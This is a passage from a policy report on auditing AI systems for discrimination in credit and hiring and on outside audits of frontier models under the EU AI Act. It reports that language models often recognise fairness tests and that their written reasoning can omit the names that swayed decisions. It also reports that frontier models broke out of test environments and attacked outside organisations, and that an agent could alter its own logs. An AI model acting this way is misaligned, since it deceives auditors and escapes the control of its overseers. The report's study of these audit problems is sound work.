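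The analyst could instead count each person in the richer area as 70% white and 30% Black, and the reverse in the poorer area. The estimated approval rates are then about 70% for white people and 60% for Black people, an impact ratio of 0.86. This method assumes that neighbours of different races have the same chance of approval, so it misses the ten-point difference between them, and a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

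Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications with self-reported race when they estimated race from location alone. Labelling people exaggerated the gaps, while fractional counting understated them. Raising the certainty required for a label from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and left 63% of applicants without a label. But fractional counting would exaggerate the gap too if Black applicants did better than their white neighbours.

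The size of these errors matters for enforcement. BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics argued that the method overstated the disparity. In small-business lending, however, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG's errors reduced the measured racial gap in approvals by 43%.

One data set can contain both kinds of error. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The method labelled about a third of the Black voters as white. In a comparison of car insurance premiums, the estimated labels made the gap with white people 29% too large for Black people, 14% too small for Asian people and 6% too small for Hispanic people. The premiums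 were averages for each postcode, age and sex, so location probably mattered more here than it would in a lender's records.

Better statistics can make estimates of racial disparity more accurate when applicants' race is not recorded. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) replaces fractional counting with a regression of approvals on each person's race probabilities. It estimates those probabilities from surnames without addresses and takes income into account. On partly simulated mortgage data from Los Angeles, this reduced the typical error in the impact ratio between Black and white applicants from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to approval among people of the same race.

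A regulator could also test BISG on a lender's mortgage customers, whose race the lender has usually recorded, before relying on it for credit cards. The best remedy is to ask applicants their race. Black and colleagues report that lenders can collect self-reported race for non-mortgage loans but generally don't, and that the acceptance of BISG gives them a reason not to.

### Why a company's own explanations are weak evidence

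When a regulator asks why a model refused someone, the company chooses which reasons to give. Suppose a lender truthfully tells a woman that her credit history was too short. The same model may approve men with equally short histories, but the explanation would not show this because it does not compare her with other applicants.

Data that the company selects have a similar weakness. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes research showing that a company can fool an auditor by offering a biased sample of decisions as proof of fairness. Every decision in the sample may be genuine. The same paper discusses "fairwashing", in which a company uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

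Lenders also write explanations with the examiner in mind. Black and colleagues found that when a model has a disparate impact, lenders often prepare a memo that lists its inputs, performance and test results, along with any alternatives and why they rejected them. One engineer said many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of searching for alternatives. Some lenders justified the disparity by pointing to lost profits or industry practice, without looking for another model.

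Such a memo is still useful if the regulator can check it. A claim that no alternative performed well enough becomes evidence once someone outside the company repeats the search. New York's regulator, for example, could check Goldman Sachs's explanations against the bank's policy and its data on other applicants.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

A company that recognizes a test can show the auditor something different from what it uses on customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about scam ads on Meta's platforms. Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. This made the platform look cleaner to the regulators than it was.

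*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore goes too far in describing black-box audit results as guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, though it lists manipulation as a problem for future work. A mismatch can also occur without bad faith, as when Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax had finished analysing it.

The simplest safeguard against auditing the wrong model is a log that records the inputs, the result and the model version at the time of each decision. The regulator runs a random sample of past applications through the model it is auditing and compares the results with the log. If the audited model gives a different result from the one in use on 1% of applications, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch.

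The company keeps the log, so the regulator needs something to check it against. Applicants who complain can supply refusal letters and loan offers that the company can no longer alter. These applicants are not a representative sample, so the regulator can't use their documents to measure a gap between groups. But a document that contradicts the log is a good reason to distrust the log.

Unannounced tests avoid the problem if the investigator can pass for an ordinary customer. This is fairly easy with advertisements and job applications but harder with loans, because an invented applicant has no credit report.

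Godinot and colleagues propose a method for auditing a company that has to know about the audit. The company runs its model on a large set of cases and commits to the answers. The auditor then looks up a random sample of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from the company which answers the auditor reads. A dishonest company can't target the sampled answers, so it has to alter answers throughout the larger set.

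The auditor also has some spot checks, which are cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps from using the company's public service. If the company alters 3% of its answers and cannot recognize the spot checks, 20 of them give the auditor a 46% chance of catching it (1 − 0.97²⁰). If the company has to alter 6%, the chance rises to 71%.

In calculations on credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that was concealing half of its gap. The chance remained very small when the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, even with 50 spot checks. The improvement depends on the company wanting to be fairly sure of passing. If it accepted an even chance of passing, it could alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and spot checks would catch it no more often, though it would fail about half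 of its audits. Looking up an answer took the auditor only between about a thousandth of a second and 3.6 seconds, depending on the database's size, but the company still has to run its model on every case in the larger set.

Zero-knowledge proofs can link the audited model more directly to the one in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines them as a way for one party to prove a statement to another without revealing anything except that it is true. A lender first gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the approved model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how the lender could then prove that its credit scores came from that model while keeping the model secret.

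A company can also use such a proof to show that its model meets a chosen standard of fairness. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system that did this for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, a negligible time for an annual audit. But the system calculates fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, not from decisions about particular applicants, so the result is not the impact ratio that a regulator would normally examine. Such certificates also rest on assumptions that can fail in practice.

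None of the investigators in the eight cases appears to have used a cryptographic proof. Even a perfect proof would cover only the model's output. Earnest's underwriters could override their model, and landlords decide what to do with a tenant's score, so a regulator would still need records of the final decisions.

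## Testing a general-purpose language model for discrimination

Most of the models in the eight cases did one job, such as scoring loan applications, but a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many. An employer can ask it whether to interview an applicant by sending it a prompt, which is text that includes the job advert, the résumé and instructions. The company that trained the model is its developer, and the employer or lender that uses it is its deployer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use such models for hiring without adapting them, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

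This arrangement makes a regulator's job harder. The deployer's instructions are part of the decision rule, so the same model can be strict for one employer and lenient for another. The developer has no fixed pool of applicants whose approval rates anyone could compare. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, because it normally picks its words partly at random. A tester can reduce this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) warns that even this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Finally, the developer can update the model, so last year's test may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

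Without a pool of applicants, researchers have to invent one, which is why most of the evidence comes from paired tests.

### A mortgage test with real applications

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, combining three credit scores with a label identifying the applicant as Black or white. In April 2024 they sent all 6,000 to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, and asked for a lending decision and an interest rate for each.

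The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files, and its suggested interest rates were 0.35 points higher. The approval gap was 13.3 points for applicants with below-average credit scores. All eight models in the study suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

A lender is unlikely to state an applicant's race in the prompt, so the researchers also ran a version that used names instead. The approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 points. They then added "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the original prompt. The approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell to 0.14 points. A reminder to comply with fair lending law worked less well.

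Two of the other models show how such a test can mislead. The smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 approved every application, so it could not show an approval gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all of the requests about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts at each. A tester who counted only the answers would miss this difference.

### Newer models and a change of direction

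In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a name associated with Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, favoured white names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. These preferences are also a legal problem, because American employment law protects white people and men too.

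The evidence for the change of direction comes from a single 2023 model. The change also doesn't hold for every task, since GPT-4 Turbo, released later, disadvantaged applicants with Black names in the mortgage test.

Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no racial gap in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and had the models rate applications, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The shares of Black and white candidates shortlisted for jobs differed by about 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error makes a gap much above half a point unlikely. The results for rankings in lending and triage are less conclusive, because those tests could have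 missed a penalty of the size that earlier research reported.

In part of the study, the researchers examined whether models behave well because they recognize a test. When the researchers showed a model one application under four names, it ranked all four equal every time. When asked the purpose of such requests, the models identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie may just mean that the applications were equally good.

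The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of qualification. Only 2% of the models' unprompted descriptions then called it a fairness test, and the researchers still found no significant racial gap.

The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their race. Being listed first moved a candidate up by about 0.11 places on average. If an employer always listed applicants alphabetically, this effect could favour ethnic groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

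### A paired test on 500 résumés

Suppose a regulator gives each of 500 résumés one name associated with white Americans and one associated with Black Americans. It sends both versions to a model with the same prompt and gets these invented results:

| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| White name: interview | 180 | 40 |
| White name: reject | 20 | 260 |

The model would interview 220 candidates with white names (44%) and 200 with Black names (40%). In 440 pairs, the name made no difference to the decision. If names had no effect at all, the other 60 pairs should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test, which several of these studies use, measures how far they depart from an even split:

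(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 361 / 60 ≈ 6.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 6.0 or more only about 1.4% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence that the names changed some decisions, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the regulator had treated the 1,000 applications as unrelated, chance could easily have explained the same four-point gap. The impact ratio is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the two groups have identical résumés, so no difference in qualifications can explain the gap.

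Suppose the model's answers also vary at random, adding 30 split pairs in each direction. The gap is still four points, but the split is now 70 to 50 and the test gives 361/120, or 3.0, which is no longer significant. The regulator can reduce this problem by sending each version several times and comparing the averages. It can also send some résumés twice under the same name to measure how often the decision changes at random.

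*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, with a white name on one application in each pair and a Black name on the other. The model treated the two applications differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. McNemar's test statistic is 1/22, or about 0.05, which is too small to indicate a racial gap.

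### Why a pass on one prompt does not carry over

The same Gemma model did much worse in a hiring test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names and pronouns on about 110 real résumés from IT workers. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were small. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, as a real employer might.

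The table shows averages across the four warnings. A positive gap means that the model favoured Black candidates.

| Model | Interview rate, simple prompt | Gap | Interview rate, with Meta's details | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 0.4 points | 80% | 2.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 0.5 points | 83% | 3.9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | −0.7 points | 54% | 10.3 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 2.0 points | 40% | 11.6 points |

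GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same details. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's text.

One possible reason is that, with the simple prompt, the models accepted nearly everyone for interview, so few candidates were close enough to the borderline for a name to matter. Suppose a model scores résumés out of 100 and gives certain names two extra points. If an employer sets a low bar and only 5 of 500 résumés fall just below it, the extra points create a gap of one percentage point. If a stricter employer sets a bar with 50 of the 500 résumés just below it, the same two extra points create a gap of ten percentage points.

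Strictness cannot fully explain the racial gap. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under one warning and 14.4 under another, although it accepted about a third of candidates both times. Some of that difference may be due to chance because there were few résumés. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before deciding largely removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

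The wording of the job advert can matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models gave women lower scores for jobs whose adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Non-white candidates got lower scores when adverts used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The prompts stated the candidate's race or sex outright, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

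Adding detail to a prompt can also narrow the gap between groups. In a lending test, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that racial differences in interest rates were generally smaller and less frequent with an expanded prompt than with a simple one. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording their instructions in two ways made no difference. A regulator can't tell in advance which changes are harmless, so it needs to test each employer's actual prompt, including the job advert, the company text and the number of candidates the model may accept.

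### What the written reasoning left out

The reasoning a language model writes before it answers can fail to reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found 63 résumés on which the model's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. Its reasoning on these résumés never mentioned race or sex as a factor.

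In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Both explanations listed the candidate's long experience as a strength, and a military background and a poorly presented résumé as concerns. The strengths outweighed the concerns in the explanation for Williams but not in the one for Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable if read alone.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. One language model suggests features of an application that might matter, and another writes versions with and without each feature. The researchers then compare the tested model's decisions on these versions and check whether its reasoning cites the feature. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in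 only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The method also found influences testers might not have thought to check, such as fluency in Spanish, which could be a proxy for ethnicity.

The reasoning still has some use. The researchers excluded many other features because the models did cite them. If a model writes that it rejected someone because of her religion, a regulator has a strong lead, but the regulator learns very little from reasoning that doesn't mention religion.

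### What access to the model's internals added

As a language model reads a prompt, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. Karvonen and Marks used these to reduce the bias. They ran a separate set of invented decisions through each model and compared its average activations for Black and white people. The difference between the averages gave a "direction" associated with race. They did the same for sex.

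They then edited the activations while the model was judging résumés. Suppose activations for Black candidates average 6 along the race direction and those for white candidates average 2. The edit sets every candidate's value to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The edit reduced the gaps to less than one point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all of them. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

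The edit also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B accepted about 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Removing a racial preference alone should not push both groups above the higher original rate, so the edit must have affected something else as well. With Mistral, the edit closed the gap by reducing Black candidates' interview rate from about 46% to 33%, while the white rate barely changed.

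Internal access was most useful for investigating a proxy variable. The researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or from a mainly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A test of outputs could not show whether this was due to race or something else about the colleges. When the researchers edited out the race direction, which they had found without using any college names, most of the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race, though the direction may carry other information too.

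Tripathy and Buckmann used access to a model's internals to test whether it might still be unsafe after passing a paired test. They found that Gemma 3 12B's activations differed between Black and white names even though its mortgage decisions did not. They multiplied the average difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. In some middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations for applicants with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect.

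They argue that tests of outputs are therefore insufficient. But the average difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 is a very large change. The experiment shows that the racial information could affect decisions under strong manipulation, not that it affected any ordinary applicant. A human loan officer can also know an applicant's race without using it. The stronger reason for concern is that an automated search found prompts that produced a large approval gap without explicitly asking for racial bias. Regulators can therefore use internal differences to decide where to test harder, but not as proof of discrimination.

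### Are names a good stand-in for race?

Nearly all these tests use names to signal race, but a name can also suggest social class, age or foreign origin, and a model may not associate it with any race at all. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a résumé study that varied only names, treats its racial labels as shorthand for what the names signal, not as anyone's real race.

This objection does little to excuse a model that fails. Real applications usually include names, so a model that marks down applicants with certain names harms those people. If it does so because the names suggest poverty, the case looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment, but the employer still has to explain why a name should count.

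Testers can also check whether any change of name has the same effect. When Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their analysis with pairs of names from the same racial group, the differences in activations were much smaller and much less able to change decisions. This suggests that the model was responding to race or something closely related to it. A test should also use many names, so that a reaction to one unusual name does not determine the result.

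The objection is much stronger against a model that passes. In the mortgage experiment, names produced an approval gap less than a sixth as large as the one explicit labels produced. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on how the prompt signalled a person's group. Removing names from résumés doesn't solve the problem either, because language models can infer candidates' ethnic background from the rest of the text. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which reports this finding, notes that it does not alone prove an effect on hiring. A regulator should therefore repeat the test with other cues, such as colleges, clubs and dialect, before it treats a pass as reassuring.

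### What only the deployer or the developer can show

As with Workday and its customers, no single company holds all the evidence. The deployer has the exact prompt, the real applications, the model's answers and the final decisions. Without the prompt, an outsider cannot test the model as the deployer uses it.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of four million real applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's hiring algorithms, which were not language models. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on Black people. The researchers could see this only by analysing each position separately, because pooling the data across positions hid it, as it can in New York's audits.

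The deployer also has the best evidence on whether the model picks good employees, and it would need that evidence to justify a disparity. Outsiders can test this only roughly. Castleman and colleagues wrote résumés that met a job's requirements, made worse versions by deleting some qualifications, and asked models to choose between the candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time, but many models did worse. Equal treatment of groups doesn't show that a model picks good employees, because a model that chose at random would also treat every group equally.

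Outsiders can use a closed model but not download it, so its developer controls access to its activations. Karvonen and Marks could edit Gemma and Mistral because anyone can download them, but they could study only the outputs of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The developer also knows what it trained the model on, how it tried to reduce bias and exactly when it changed the model, while a deployer may notice only that the answers have changed.

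*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of models for screening job applicants, recommends testing on real applicants' data and repeating the tests after every model update. The deployer therefore has to know about each update, and the developer has to keep the old version available long enough for someone to run both versions on the same applications.

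## What the cases teach about outside audits of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, already let some outsiders test them, mainly for dangerous abilities such as hacking. As in the discrimination cases, the company being examined holds most of the evidence. Five things helped the regulators in those cases, or would have: a legal power to demand records, a reviewer who sees more than the company's own totals, retained logs, a burden of proof that shifts to the company when it refuses access, and an auditor the company did not choose. Most of these would also help outside auditors of frontier models, but some are much less useful when the harm is rare or has not happened yet.

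### A legal power to demand access

Facebook refused to give HUD data on who saw housing ads, so HUD brought its charge without any measurements. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also needed a company's consent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave the agency access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it.

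The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its safety documentation and any other information needed to check compliance, and the developer risks a fine if its answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

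*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission can request for such an evaluation: the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. No investigator in the eight discrimination cases got nearly as much access.

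If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. New York City, by comparison, can fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation of its bias audit law.

The July regulation allows the Commission to block a model in an urgent case if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer broke the law. This seems to contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and can do no more than impose fines. Scannell is more convincing when he adds that a ban might not matter if the model remains available on the internet.

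A power to demand records is also weaker if lawyers can withhold them as privileged, as Workday's did with its bias tests. Privilege is narrower in EU law, at least in competition cases. The Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that it does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, a developer could not shield its safety tests by putting its in-house lawyers in charge of them, though it might still try with an outside firm.

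The main American laws on frontier models, in California and New York, rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use any. The law gives no state agency a right to test the model.

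New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card. In that investigation, the department could examine Goldman Sachs's applicant records, but the RAISE Act as signed requires reports from AI developers, not access to their models.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

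The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reports that more than 30 companies received them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about models that broke out of their test environments. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

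According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its power to test either company's models.

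The companies' best defence is probably that the Act exempts research, testing and development on models that have not reached the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as done deliberately to gather data, and neither company has said it meant its models to attack anyone.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this does not give enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

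The Commission's strongest argument may be the wording of article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The companies could answer that this duty begins only when the model reaches the market. Both readings are plausible, and no court has chosen between them.

If the companies win that argument, the Commission may be unable to demand access to a model before its release. This would be a serious gap for a model that can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Discrimination law rarely has this problem, because a hiring model doesn't affect applicants until an employer uses it.

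### What equality bodies can ask for

The AI Act also gives powers to national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the Dutch and French equality bodies that ruled on Facebook's job ads. In its original form, *Article 77* let them demand the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. If the documents were not enough to establish a violation, they could ask the market surveillance authority, the national agency that enforces the Act's rules on such systems, to organise a test.

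The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, began as a proposal to streamline cooperation between equality bodies and market surveillance authorities, as Mondaq describes it. Under the Commission's proposal, an equality body would request documents from the authority, which would get them from the company if necessary. This could add delay, but an equality body with few staff may be more effective with a product regulator's support. Many of the documents will not exist for some time, because the amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027.

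Article 77 covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models themselves. If an employer screens applicants with a language model, an equality body could seek the documents on the hiring system, but only the AI Office could demand access to the underlying model. The two would have to cooperate to examine the whole decision. The AI Office may have other priorities, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

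### Seeing more than the company's totals

Guidehouse calculated its coverage figures from Meta's own totals, so they matched Meta's exactly. An outside evaluator who only reads a frontier developer's test results relies on the developer in much the same way. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders criticizes the AI Act for basing its most demanding duties on developers' declarations about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used.

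The code of practice is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it, but Meta did not sign. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models, unless a model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), adequate access for evaluators under the code could include the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

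*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for giving auditors more than the ability to send prompts. Testers limited to prompts have to guess which ones will make a model misbehave. With white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals, they can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer and use this to search systematically for harmful prompts. They can also give the model a little extra training to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the developer's documentation, data and internal test results, which help them decide where to look.

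Access to a model's internals is more valuable in audits of frontier models than it was in the eight discrimination cases, none of which depended on reading a model's weights. Investigators in those cases wanted to know how a system treated ordinary applicants, and they could learn that from records. An auditor of a frontier model often needs to know what a determined criminal could get it to do, which ordinary use may never reveal.

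Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
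| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match their access level AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. The code calls for signatories to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, so on this reading black-box access (AL1) will often be too little.

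When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its outputs, sometimes with its reasoning. They received limited information that they often could not verify, and they had days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that longer periods let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again.

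AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies, proposed a different scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026). Its four levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This scale is more useful to a regulator because the level of access alone doesn't show how much an evaluator could learn. An evaluator with a model's weights for two days may learn less than one who can prompt it for two months.

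### Testing the product people use

A company may offer the same model as a public chatbot and through an interface that lets software developers send prompts directly to the model. The company can add instructions, web searches and filters to the chatbot that the developer interface lacks, so an auditor who tests only one may learn little about the other.

An auditor might use only the developer interface to measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers about how to vote. The company could then reasonably object that some of the chatbot's safeguards were inactive during the test.

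An auditor can avoid the dispute by asking the same questions through the developer interface and on the website. Suppose 300 questions produce 100 wrong answers through the developer interface and 30 on the website. Voters who use the website then face an error rate of 10%, and the product's extra features prevent up to 70 of the 100 errors. If the website also produced 100 errors, those features would not be helping voters. The developer interface would still matter, because other companies build products with it.

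An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities needs both versions for another reason. Testing the model without its safeguards shows what a criminal could do after getting round them, while testing the public product shows how hard that would be. The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of these questions ENISA's results will answer.

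### Logs that the model cannot change

Massachusetts required Earnest to keep records of each lending decision for only four years, too short for a case like its own. The EU's record-keeping period for frontier models better matches its time limit for fines. Companies that sign the code must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period.

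To investigate a break-out, an auditor needs records of what the model did, not just records of safety work. These should show which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, which commands it sent and when a person first noticed. A summary the company wrote afterwards can't replace them, just as a lender's explanation for refusing a loan is weak evidence until someone checks it against the file.

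A frontier model acting as an agent might also be able to alter the record of its own actions if it is good at hacking, which Earnest's scorecard could not do. The developer should therefore copy each log entry, as it is written, to a system the agent cannot reach. An auditor could then compare the two copies and check both against the records of any outside organisation the agent contacted. Hugging Face, for example, would have its own traces of the attack.

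### When a company refuses access

The Dutch equality body ruled against Meta because test ads had created a presumption of discrimination and Meta failed to rebut it. The AI Act has no equivalent presumption for frontier models. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but it cannot conclude from the refusal alone that the model is dangerous.

A general presumption of danger would be unfair. In *Danfoss*, the workers first had to show a gap in pay, and in *Meister*, the employer's silence was not enough for the applicant to win. A developer told to prove that its model will never cause a disaster would have no such gap to explain and no test that could satisfy the regulator, so it would lose even if it were honest and its model were safe.

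A narrower rule would work better: if a company refuses the access needed to check one of its claims, the regulator should treat that claim as unproven. For example, if a developer says its filters block 99% of requests for help with malware but won't let anyone test them, the regulator would judge the model as if it had no filters. The company could still keep its secret and rely on other evidence.

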